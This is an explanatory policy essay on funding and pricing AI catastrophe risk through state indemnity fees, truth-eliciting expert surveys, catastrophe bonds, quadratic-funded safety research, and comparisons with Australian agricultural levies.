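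Weil argued against a tax on AI risk in the AXRP interview, before Trout's proposal appeared. He reasoned that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one AI model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size. He added that a government able to measure the danger in advance could simply decide which models to allow. This is a reasonable objection to a fee that depends only on compute, but a weaker objection to a fee that reflects each developer's precautions.

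### Working out the price

The basic fee is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss gives a fee of $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk would pay $500 million less, so it would be willing to spend up to that much to halve it. The fee is meant to make the developer's saving equal the precaution's value to the public, which is also $500 million.

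The result is very different when the disaster kills a large part of humanity. Suppose it kills 330 million people, about the population of the United States, and the agency values each life at $10 million. The loss is $3,300 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of the disaster gives a fee of $3.3 trillion.

| Disaster | Loss | Fee at a probability of 0.1% | Probability at which the fee is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
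| Large economic disaster | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| As costly as COVID-19 was to the United States | $16 trillion | $16 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| 330 million deaths | $3,300 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Eight billion deaths | $80,000 trillion | $80 trillion | 1 in 80 million |

No developer could pay $3.3 trillion for a training run, so the fee would amount to a ban. It would also stop working as a price, because a developer that cut the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would still owe $330 billion.

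Experts' estimates of the danger are far from the figures in the last column. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. The lower figure, spread evenly over 10,000 training runs, implies a fee of $800 billion per run. Anyone who accepted such an estimate would have to conclude that the fee should be high enough to stop the training, and the survey would mainly determine whether developers may train large models at all.

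Weil accepts this consequence. He writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the system is working when a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. Trout cares more about keeping premiums affordable, because advanced AI may also bring large benefits that its developers are never paid for. In response, Weil proposes subsidising those benefits directly while still charging for the whole risk.

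The agency that values the losses would therefore have great power. Using $1 trillion as the worst case would make the fee an ordinary business expense, while counting every life at the usual rate would shut down the largest developers unless they could show that the risk was tiny. An agency under pressure to keep the industry running could limit the loss it counts. With a limit of $200 billion, the fee for a 0.1% risk would be $200 million whether the disaster killed thousands of people or everyone, and developers would save nothing by making the worst outcomes less severe. A cap on what developers owe in court does not have this effect, as long as the agency still calculates the fee from the full loss.

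### A tax in the form of insurance

Ordinary insurance collects money from many customers and pays those who suffer a loss. Insurance against human extinction cannot work this way, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Trout acknowledges that governments too are judgment-proof for such risks, meaning they could not pay the damages. He adds that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others.

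A government could still compensate victims of a smaller catastrophe, such as a $1 trillion disaster, at least in part, and might need reserves or the ability to borrow to do so. It needs no reserve for extinction, so it can spend that part of the premium income immediately.

The fee also lacks the financial discipline that the word "insurance" implies. An insurer that charges too little loses money when claims arrive, and Weil argues in his 2026 essay that a premium is a reliable signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. He expects private insurers to leave extreme risks out of their prices because they could never pay the claims. An official who set the extinction fee too low would never face a claim either, so the fee's accuracy depends entirely on how the government obtains its estimates.

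### When cover reduces care

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because somebody else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss illustrates how much depends on the design:

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | What it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | $25 million |
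| State pays everything; fee reflects the developer's precautions | $1 billion | $500 million |
| State pays everything; fee ignores precautions | $1 billion | Nothing |
| State pays only what the developer cannot; fee reflects precautions | $1 billion | $500 million |
| State pays only what the developer cannot; fee ignores precautions | $1 billion | $25 million |

A full indemnity with a badly designed fee is worse for safety than no insurance. The developer pays a large sum, but once it has decided to train the model, it gains nothing by being careful. However, even a crude fee may discourage the developer from training the model.

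The last two rows show a way to limit the damage. If the developer has to lose its own assets before the state pays anything, it keeps at least the incentive it had without insurance. Weil prefers this kind of cover, though victims may have to wait while courts establish what a bankrupt company can pay. An insurer can also inspect its customers and refuse cover to those that ignore its conditions, but then it no longer relies on the premium alone.

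### Trout's reassessment

In 2024 Trout treated judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages owed, as the main reason to expect too little care from AI developers. In a December 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout concludes that it is not the main reason, a result that "came as a surprise". Trout examines which developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurance could cover.

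Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI also looked fairly secure because of Elon Musk's fortune and a valuable supercomputer. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to judge, because their investors might either provide the money or rush to withdraw.

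These judgments date from mid-2025, when the younger companies' finances were changing quickly. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, so the $20 billion bill would have equalled ten years of revenue. If revenue grew tenfold, the bill would equal one year's revenue, and Trout's conclusion would be more convincing for Anthropic. But a fast-growing company may not have $20 billion to spare. OpenAI's revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, yet by one estimate it lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026.

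Trout also guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition about two people, but it fits the other pressures Trout describes: the race for market share, research that benefits rivals, a reputation that the whole industry shares, and overconfident founders.

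The $20 billion test is of little use for judging the disasters that the state's fee is meant to cover. A $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of any one of these companies, and a repeat of COVID-19's $16 trillion cost would exceed their combined net assets. The 2025 paper therefore keeps the state fee as an option for risks that private insurers cannot cover. Weil also still holds that the largest harms would greatly exceed AI companies' liquidation value.

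A fee could also influence companies that are rich enough to pay for the harm. Trout argued in 2024 that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because caution slows their rivals down. A developer whose leaders think a disaster is practically impossible will ignore even unlimited liability, since it never expects to be sued. But it would still have to pay a $1 billion fee, based on other people's estimates of the risk, before training begins.

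## Getting honest risk estimates to set the premiums

The indemnity fee is a probability multiplied by a loss, and the developer that pays it usually knows more about the probability than anyone else. If the developer's own tests reveal a dangerous fault, it can keep the fee down by not reporting the fault. Convincing the government that the risk is half its true size lowers the fee as much as halving the risk would.

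Forecasters of everyday events can less easily distort their estimates, because people can check them against what happens. An employer can pay a weather forecaster by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. This doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Ten training runs without a disaster are 99% likely if the risk is 0.1% per run and 99.99% likely if it is 0.001%, so that record would hardly distinguish an honest estimate from one that is a hundred times too low.

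Paying experts by results can even encourage false answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that experts have little interest in rewards they would receive after a global catastrophe. An expert paid this way does best to report no risk, since the money is useful only if the disaster never happens.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Trout would score each answer against the other respondents' answers instead of waiting for outcomes. The survey uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 2004. Every respondent answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether the risk is above or below 1%, and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Their pay depends on the sum of two scores:

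information score = ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ), for the answer k that the respondent chose

prediction score = Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ/x̄ₖ), summed over all the possible answers

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ is the respondent's own prediction.

Suppose 40% of the experts answer "above 1%" when everyone had predicted 25%. Each of them scores ln(40/25) = 0.47 for that answer, while the other 60% score ln(60/75) = −0.22 for theirs. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than predicted. Experts also get a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The prediction of 25% scores −0.05. All the scores add up to zero, so money only moves between experts unless the organiser adds a flat fee.

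The formula favours honesty if people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of a survey about exaggerating tax deductions. People who exaggerate think the habit is more common than scrupulous people do. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and scrupulous people expect the same of "no".

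The beliefs in an example from Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, can be applied to AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model is of a kind in which 80% of experts would find warning signs, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. An expert who finds warning signs expects 76% of the others to find them too, and one who finds none expects 34%. If the group is large and the others are honest, the expected information scores are:

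| What the expert found | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| No warning signs | 0.14 | −0.79 |

### What the proof assumes

Honesty is only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium here, meaning that it is a respondent's best strategy if the others also answer honestly. Prelec's proof also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, that those who see the same evidence draw the same conclusion, and that the group is large. Lehmann notes that real respondents often start from very different beliefs, and that some dishonest equilibria pay at least as well as the honest one.

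Group size matters a great deal. With only three experts in the warning-signs example, one who finds warning signs expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting them and 0.30 for hiding them. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with three or more respondents:

1. The organiser takes another respondent's prediction of how many people will report warning signs, say 34%.
2. It raises this figure by 34 points if the first respondent reports warning signs and lowers it by 34 points if not.
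3. It scores the result, 68% or 0%, against a third respondent's answer, using a proper scoring rule.

An honest answer moves the figure towards what the respondent believes. In the example, the expert who found warning signs expects to score 0.79 by answering honestly and 0.66 by lying, not counting the separate score for their own prediction. Nobody has to pay. But the method handles only yes-or-no questions, so to set a premium the government would have to ask whether the risk is above 0.01%, above 0.1% and so on.

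The original serum can handle several ranges at once, but the results can be odd. In a survey of energy experts that Lehmann describes, forecasts that oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% earned high scores, while a forecast of 26–50% earned a negative score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that disagreement about the predictions also distorts the scores. If half of the experts in the 40% example had predicted 5% and the other half 45%, the geometric mean would be 15% instead of 25%. The score for "above 1%" would rise from 0.47 to 0.98 even though nobody had changed their answer.

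The serum also gives little reward for honesty when everyone already knows how the group will answer. This is a serious problem when only the developer knows about a fault. Suppose outside experts, working from published evidence, split 25 to 75 between two answers, and everyone predicts exactly that. Both answers then score about zero, so the developer gains nothing by revealing what it knows. The serum rewards people for evidence that others are likely to have seen too, but the government most needs evidence that nobody else has.

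### Trout's safeguards

Trout expects developers to understate the risk and to expect other developers to do the same. The vast majority of respondents would therefore be independent experts, so everyone could expect mostly honest answers. Insurers and government agencies without a conflict of interest could also take part. A developer would have to answer the latest survey before training a new frontier model.

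Trout would also raise the payouts until developers gained more by answering honestly than they saved by lowering their fee. Suppose the government averages 200 answers, and the loss is $1 trillion. A developer that reports no risk instead of 0.1% lowers its fee by $5 million. If it loses 0.46 points by lying, as the expert with warning signs does, each point has to be worth at least $11 million. At that rate, an honest expert who answered "below 1%" in the 40% example would owe about $3 million. Few professors would accept those terms, so the government would need a much higher rate for developers than for everyone else.

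Developers could still agree to give the same false answers. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. The proposal would also bar participants from privately surveying experts just before the official survey, because they might base their predictions on the results instead of their own evidence. But researchers already publish surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, and the ban would not stop participants from reading them.

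The remaining safeguard is to leave a developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee. As in a Clarke-Groves tax, the developer then cannot change its own fee by what it reports, though it can still change its rivals' fees. Suppose 95 independent experts and five developers all believe that the risk is 0.1%, and each developer's fee depends on the average of the other 99 estimates. If four developers report 10% instead, the average for the fifth rises to 0.5%, and its fee rises from $1 billion to $5 billion.

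Trout sees this temptation as useful, because it gives each developer a reason to break any agreement to understate the risk. But it doesn't stop developers from overstating the risk. Unlike a Clarke-Groves tax, Trout's fee doesn't charge them for the losses their reports impose on others. The fines for collusion also wouldn't apply to a developer that exaggerates on its own.

The government could use the median answer instead of the average. The fifth developer's fee would then stay at $1 billion whatever its rivals said. But honest warnings from a few developers would have no effect either, even though the survey was supposed to use what developers know.

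### Tests of the serum

Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. Some participants received a bonus for every item they claimed to know, which gave them a reason to lie. The table shows the share of made-up items that participants claimed to recognise.

| | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay and bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum and bonus |
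|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 133 people, 10-cent bonus | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: 117 people, 25-cent bonus | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

In another experiment with a bonus, participants who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the made-up items, compared with 21% under the serum. The serum also brought hypothetical votes closer to real ones. In a vote on whether everyone should give $4 to an arts agency, 44% were in favour when the money was real and 76% when it was hypothetical. When the money was hypothetical but the serum was used, 47% were in favour.

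These results are encouraging, but the experiments were designed so that honesty paid more. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to know every item would have earned about $4 more in bonuses, while an honest person could expect about $8 from the serum. A developer could easily gain more from lowering its fee than from any payout the government offered.

Lehmann also objects that most studies of the serum told participants that honest answers would earn more. Participants may have believed this without knowing how the scoring worked, so the studies may have measured the effect of that assurance rather than of the formula. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem in one experiment by showing 27 people their earnings after each item, with no explanation. Participants claimed to know made-up items less often as the survey went on. A developer would have its advisers study the formula, but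 that may not make answers more honest. In *Belief Elicitation*, a study of a different scoring rule, more than 40% of reports were false when participants had clear information about their incentives, even though they knew the true probability.

Other tests gave mixed results. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and found that truth-telling incentives led more of them to admit to questionable research practices, especially the least defensible ones. Lehmann reports that Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect on donations. When students voted on giving money to a public good, 40% said yes when the money was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when the serum was used. A survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found no difference between what people said about their health and well-being with and without such incentives.

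Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction, a related method, by having participants play a game repeatedly. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Developers that answer the same survey every year would have similar opportunities to learn which false reports pay better.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full to participants in a test of peer betting, which pays people for correctly betting on what others will answer. Participants could do unpaid tasks to gather more evidence. Those paid through peer betting did more of these tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those paid according to the true answer. This is better evidence that scoring people against one another can make them work harder, though the participants were only identifying a box of coloured marbles.

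### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler approach is to have good forecasters predict one another's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides the forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to look hard for the truth, their own best estimate is also their best prediction of that group's median.

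In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Participants under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. However, participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, rather than those of a group like their own. Lehmann points out that this gave them an unusually good reason to aim for the truth.

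Forecasters could also settle on an easy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They win the same prize whether they all say zero or all do serious research and say 500 million. Including at least one person known to be diligent helps, because the others then have to do the research to match that person's answer.

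Secret information is again a weakness, because forecasters have no reason to use a fact that the other group is unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if the fact is hidden inside an AI company and each outsider has a 0.1% chance of finding it, there is a 95% chance that all 50 miss it.

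### Tournaments on existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They suggest also measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did this with superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

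*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how participants' estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause varied with how well they predicted the other participants.

| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The forecasters who best predicted others' estimates may have understood the opposing arguments better, which would be a reason to give their low estimates more weight. But people also find a group easier to predict when their views are close to the group's. And understanding other forecasters is different from understanding AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

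Prizes can distort forecasts too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a popular forecasting site, does not always reward people for their best forecasts. Choosing superforecasters from the top 2% of its users also distorts forecasts, because someone who needs an exceptional score may do better with a bold guess than an honest one. A survey that sets premiums should therefore pay every respondent, not just the winners, according to their score.

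### Audits and bond prices

An auditor with access to a developer's models and test results could find faults that surveys are likely to miss. Trout prefers a survey partly because it should cost less than inspections, and because developers can report what their secrets imply about the risk without revealing the secrets. But an auditor wouldn't have to rely on developers being willing to report this. The auditor would need to be independent of the developer, and would still have to turn its findings into a probability. The government could combine the two methods by giving audit results to the survey's experts, who would otherwise know little about how developers' precautions differ.

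Catastrophe bonds would add the judgment of investors who lose money if they underestimate the risk. In AI Frontiers' proposal, each developer pays investors a yearly rate equal to the expected loss plus that loss times a risk multiple. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the rate is 10% to 14%. The multiple on past catastrophe bonds has been roughly 2 to 5, and higher for new or poorly understood risks.

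The government could not infer a probability from the price alone. A rate of 12% is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or with an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2. Investors may also demand a higher rate because an AI disaster would probably hurt their other investments. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers had assumed, but investors might equally stay away because they couldn't judge the danger.

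The price would also depend on what triggers a payout, such as a court ruling, a measurable event or total losses across the industry. Investors who lose all their money in a $1 billion disaster would lose no more in a $1 trillion one, so the bond's price is little help in estimating the largest risks. Differences in what developers pay would partly come from auditors, because the proposal adds a surcharge based on an independent index of each company's safety practices. Bond prices are therefore most useful as a check on estimates of smaller disasters. Insurers' own risk models could provide a similar check.

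### Turning many estimates into one premium

Even if all the experts are honest, the government has to combine their estimates. Suppose 60 of 100 experts put the risk of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, 30 put it at 0.1% and 10 put it at 10%.

| Method | Combined estimate | Fee | What a developer saves if every expert halves their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | $100 million | $50 million |
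| Geometric mean | 0.04% | $400 million | $200 million |
| Average | 1.04% | $10.4 billion | $5.2 billion |

The average is the natural choice if each expert is equally likely to be right, because it gives the expected loss. But the ten most worried experts then account for almost the whole fee, and one respondent who says 10% instead of 0.1% adds about $1 billion to it. The median is harder to manipulate this way, but it doesn't reflect how large the minority thinks the risk is.

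The choice of method also determines which precautions developers will take. A precaution that halves the risk and costs $150 million would be worth buying if the fee were based on the average or geometric mean of the estimates, but not if it were based on the median. The Bayesian Truth Serum can reward honest answers, but it doesn't determine how to combine them. Lawmakers would do well to choose the method before the survey, when nobody yet knows which one would give the lowest fee.

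## Spending premium income on safety research

A developer facing a $1 billion fee has a reason to pay for research that would make its next model safer, but free riding remains a problem because many findings would cut rivals' fees too. Trout's 2024 plan addresses this by returning part of the fee income to the industry as research money:

1. Developers and partner research institutions propose projects.
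2. Each developer gives as much as it likes to the projects it expects to lower its fee.
3. The state tops up each project from fee income by quadratic funding, which favours projects with several backers.
4. Experts take the results into account in the next survey, and fees fall if they think the risk has fallen.

Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers can already see from the survey questions which dangers raise their fees. The plan also means that only the developers have to coordinate. Without fees, countless potential victims would have to pool their money to pay for their own protection.

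### Why the fee has to match the harm

Quadratic funding yields the amount of research that is best for the contributors. The public does not contribute, so this amount is best for the public only if developers gain as much from research as the public does. Charging each developer a fee equal to the expected harm from its models meets this condition. If research cuts the expected harm from one developer's models by $30 million, that developer's fee falls by $30 million. The developers' combined savings therefore equal the total reduction in expected harm.

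In the earlier example of a research fund, suppose a fund of size F cuts the expected harm from developers A, B and C by 6√F, 4√F and 2√F. The table shows what happens if their fees reflect less or more than the full harm. The public's net gain is the harm prevented minus the full cost of the fund.

| Fee as a share of expected harm | Contributions from A, B and C | State's match | Fund | Public's net gain |
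|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25, 1, 0.25 | 5.5 | 9 | 27 |
| 100% | 9, 4, 1 | 22 | 36 | 36 |
| 150% | 20.25, 9, 2.25 | 49.5 | 81 | 27 |
| 200% | 36, 16, 4 | 88 | 144 | 0 |

In this example, the fund grows with the square of the fee, so halving the fee cuts the fund to a quarter. If an agency counted only $200 billion of a $1 trillion loss, the fund would be 1.4. A fee 50% too high costs the public as much as one 50% too low, and a fee twice the correct level wastes the whole gain on research worth less than it costs.

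The fee also has to reflect the research. Experts can only take account of results they know about, which gives developers a reason to publish. But Trout wants the programme to expire eventually, and developers will ignore any harm prevented after that. If a discovery reduced harm equally in each of the next twenty years and the fees ended after five, developers' savings would equal only a quarter of the harm prevented, and the fund would be 2.25. Private insurers that took over the risk could preserve the incentive if their premiums reflected the research.

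### A handful of competing contributors

The quadratic funding rounds described earlier had hundreds or thousands of donors, while Trout's might have five. This makes fraud easier to prevent, since the state knows which companies pay the fee and can count each company and its subsidiaries as one donor. Agreements between donors are a bigger danger, since A, B and C would push the fund to nine times the efficient amount if they acted as one.

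Competition has the opposite effect. If each developer counts every dollar a rival saves as a 25-cent loss to itself, C would lose more from the others' savings than it gained from its own, so it would contribute nothing. A would contribute about 5.1 and B about 1, and the fund would be about 10.6.

Developers may also prefer research that helps only themselves. Quadratic funding partly guards against this, because a project with a single backer gets no match. But if a developer spends $9 million on monitoring its own model and a rival adds a token $10,000, the state has to add about $600,000. Two developers could easily exchange such favours. Trout says the scheme will need basic defences against collusion. The state could, for example, ignore very small contributions or match only projects that publish their results.

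Developers might also back research because it improves their products, and this is harder to prevent. The state would match those contributions too, even if the research made models more capable and so increased the risk that the fees are meant to reduce.

Trout acknowledges that quadratic funding needs more testing. The most useful experiments would involve a few participants who compete with one another and can talk before they contribute.

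### Fee income and the research budget

Fee income need not equal the best research budget, because income depends on how much risk remains and the best budget depends on how much another dollar of research would reduce that risk. Suppose the fees of A, B and C total 80 before any research. The efficient fund of 36 would prevent 72 of harm, so later fees would bring in only 8, less than the 22 needed for the state's match. If the fees had started at 1,000, they would still bring in 928, far more than the match requires.

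The state could save some early income for later years, use ordinary taxes to cover a shortfall, or return a surplus to the treasury. If it instead limits the match to its income, contributors no longer determine how much research takes place. In the version Pasquini analyses, they pay only to move a fixed pool of money between projects, and the price rises as contributions come in. If the full rule called for five times the available money, contributors would stop giving once moving another dollar brought them less than $5 of extra benefit. Pasquini also assumes that contributors know one another's preferences, but rival developers would have reason to hide theirs.

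Spending premiums on research also leaves less money to compensate victims. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year for ten years, the state could save $50 billion before interest. That would cover a $20 billion accident but only 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the state would then have to borrow most of the money anyway. It could keep a reserve for smaller disasters and spend the rest on research, as long as another dollar of research prevented more than a dollar of expected harm.

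### A broker that charges for speed

Trout's programme needs a government that can make developers pay. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. A broker arranges deals in which developers share computing power, data or designs. Because these deals bring advanced AI closer, the broker charges for the extra danger and spends the fee on alignment research.

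The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which two developers decide when to launch a powerful system. Suppose a safe launch is worth $100 billion, of which the first developer gets 80% and the second 20%. The first pays $10 billion to launch. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each developer $1 trillion. The first developer then expects to lose $38 billion and the second $82 billion. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but each would rather be first than second, so they race.

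Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "Suicide Region". With these numbers, it runs from about $18.5 billion to $153 billion. Research that made a launch safer would shrink the range, but eliminating it would require cutting the chance of disaster from 10% to about 0.33%.

#### The fee

Kapelko sets the fee for a deal at

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where D is the damage from a disaster, k is the factor by which the deal multiplies the developers' value, and μ is the yearly growth of that value. The chance of a safe launch after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), so λ measures how quickly the research works.

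Suppose five years of research make a launch 90% safe and the developers' value grows by 50% a year. A deal that adds 1% to their value saves each developer about a week, or two weeks in total under the formula. Two more weeks of research would have made the launch about 0.18 percentage points safer. With damage of $1 trillion, the fee is about $1.8 billion.

On these figures, the gain from cooperation would probably not cover the fee, although Kapelko expects it to exceed any reasonable fee. Two developers worth $15 billion each would gain only $0.3 billion from the deal. A larger deal would not help, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. The developers would have to be worth more than $184 billion together for any deal to pay, and in the model they launch long before reaching that value. Deals could pay before a launch only if the disaster cost less than about $200 billion, so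 the broker would have no customers for the most dangerous launches.

Developers could also make deals without the broker. Kapelko assumes that finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking compliance would cost them more than the fee, which is hard to believe when the fee is $1.8 billion. The broker would also exclude developers that made private deals with partners it had introduced. With so few developers, exclusion could be a serious threat, but only if future deals through the broker were worth having.

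#### Research that does not raise capabilities

Kapelko's main condition is that the research must add little to what AI systems can do. If a share ρ of the money ends up advancing capabilities, only the remaining 1 − ρ makes a launch safer. The fund has to make launches safe enough before the leading developer is ready to race. Kapelko proves that above a critical value of ρ, the fund fails however many deals it makes.

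The critical value depends on how much time is left. Suppose a dollar of safety research speeds up safety learning by as much as a dollar of leaked money speeds up growth. With the same numbers as before, the fund can tolerate a leak of about 49% if the leader is worth a third of the value at which it would start to race, but only about 20% if it is worth three-quarters of that value.

A more exact version of the model gives a less favorable result. Once leaks account for most of the growth in capabilities, quadrupling the fund's income halves the time it needs but cuts the time available by three-quarters. Any leak therefore makes the scheme fail if the fund's income becomes large enough.

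Kapelko would control leakage by funding only projects whose results have a low correlation with general capability across AI benchmarks. This measure comes from *Safetywashing* (2024) by Ren and colleagues. The state in Trout's proposal could apply the same test before matching developers' contributions. But the test needs benchmark results, and exploratory research on rare catastrophes may have none. Kapelko also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, particularly from interpretability research.

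Kapelko replies that even a badly filtered fund would do no worse than today's unfiltered grants, but today's funders don't arrange deals that speed up the race. The proof similarly leaves the deals' speed-up out of the leading developer's progress. Kapelko also says the fee rises with developers' value, which would let the fund keep pace with a faster race. But the formula doesn't include that value, and faster growth lowers the fee. The paper suggests possible sources for estimates of its other quantities but gives no estimates, so the scheme remains an untested theory.

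### Australia's research levies

Australia has long paid for farm research with compulsory levies matched by the government. It has levies on more than 70 farm, fishery and forestry products, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Guide to agricultural levy proposals* (2026). The guide gives free riding as the reason. About 76% of the country's broadacre farms, which grow crops or graze livestock over large areas, turn over less than A$1 million, so few can afford their own research. They also cannot easily stop neighbours from using the results.

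A levy usually starts with the industry:

1. An industry body proposes a rate and a purpose, such as research or marketing.
2. It consults the producers who would pay and shows that a majority support the levy.
3. After a period for objections, the minister decides whether to put the levy into law.
4. Selling agents, abattoirs and other businesses at narrow points in the supply chain collect the money.
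5. The department passes the research money to one of 15 research and development corporations.

According to DAFF's *Research and development corporations*, the government generally pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. In an industry that produces A$10 billion a year, the government therefore matches levy money dollar for dollar up to A$50 million.

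A compulsory levy can work well even without government matching. If A, B and C had to share the cost of their research fund equally and voted on its size, A would want 81, B 36 and C 9. A majority would settle on B's choice, which is efficient here because B's interest is the average of the three. If the government matched every dollar, B would want 144, which would be efficient only if the rest of the public gained as much from the research as the developers did.

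#### What the levies pay for and return

Producers' levies supplied about A$573 million of the A$1.3 billion that the corporations spent in 2023–24, according to the farming publication AFDJ. ABARES, the government's farm economics bureau, estimated in *Agricultural research and development (R&D) investment in Australia* that total funding for the country's agricultural research was about A$3 billion in 2024–25.

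ABARES also estimates that each dollar invested in agricultural research returns almost A$8 to farmers over ten years. The estimate covers all agricultural research, not just the corporations' work. It is also an average, whereas setting the budget requires knowing the return on an additional dollar.

The most thorough criticism comes from *Rural research and development corporations* (2011) by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisers. The Commission credited the model with keeping public money away from research of little practical value and helping producers adopt results sooner. But it found that the corporations neglected research with broader benefits, that producers had good financial reasons to pay for much of the other research themselves, and that the match gave them no incentive to contribute more over time.

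It recommended halving the limit on the full match over ten years and adding 20 cents for each dollar above that limit. It also proposed a new, government-funded corporation for broader rural research. The government declined to lower the limit.

An AI research fund could have the same faults. Developers would know which projects were practical, but they might neglect work that mainly helped the public and use the match for research they would have funded anyway. The state could therefore set aside part of the premium income for research that no developer wanted to back.

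#### The cattle levy vote

Producers of grass-fed cattle pay a levy of A$5 for each animal they sell. *Has the $5/hd cattle levy delivered value?* (Nason, 2026) reports that a review committee concluded in October 2026 that the levy had delivered value overall, but that several programmes needed stronger justification. The committee found the clearest benefits in access to foreign markets, systems that assure buyers of the beef's safety and origin, and the outside research money that the levy attracts. The value of the industry's output had more than doubled since 2009, but the committee could not separate the levy's effect from those of the weather, exchange rates and trade agreements.

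The committee recommended raising the levy to A$6 from July 2028. *Grassfed cattle levy vote gets up* (Condon, 2026) reports that 54% of votes in November were in favour, a surprisingly narrow margin after dozens of consultation meetings. Goat producers rejected an increase in their own levy by 62% to 38%. The cattle levy has about 48,000 payers, and often no more than 20% took part in past votes.

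The president of Cattle Australia, which proposed the increase, attributed any protest vote to a mistaken belief that most of the extra money would go to the industry's existing research and marketing company. Condon's *Where to from here for grassfed cattle levy process?* (2026) also reports that one producer voted no because he thought the increase would start immediately. A few AI developers would be much easier to inform than cattle producers, but they might also distrust whoever spent their money. If their levy needed majority support, three developers out of five could block it. The experts' estimates would determine Trout's fee, so it would not depend on the developers' votes.

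## Research paid for by insurers themselves

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to fund safety research, because preventing accidents reduces the claims it pays. Developers would still provide the money through their premiums, but the spending would not need a minister's approval or a vote on a levy. Trout (2024) left insurers out of the state indemnity plan, but Trout's December 2025 paper gives them the main role for catastrophes small enough for private money to cover.

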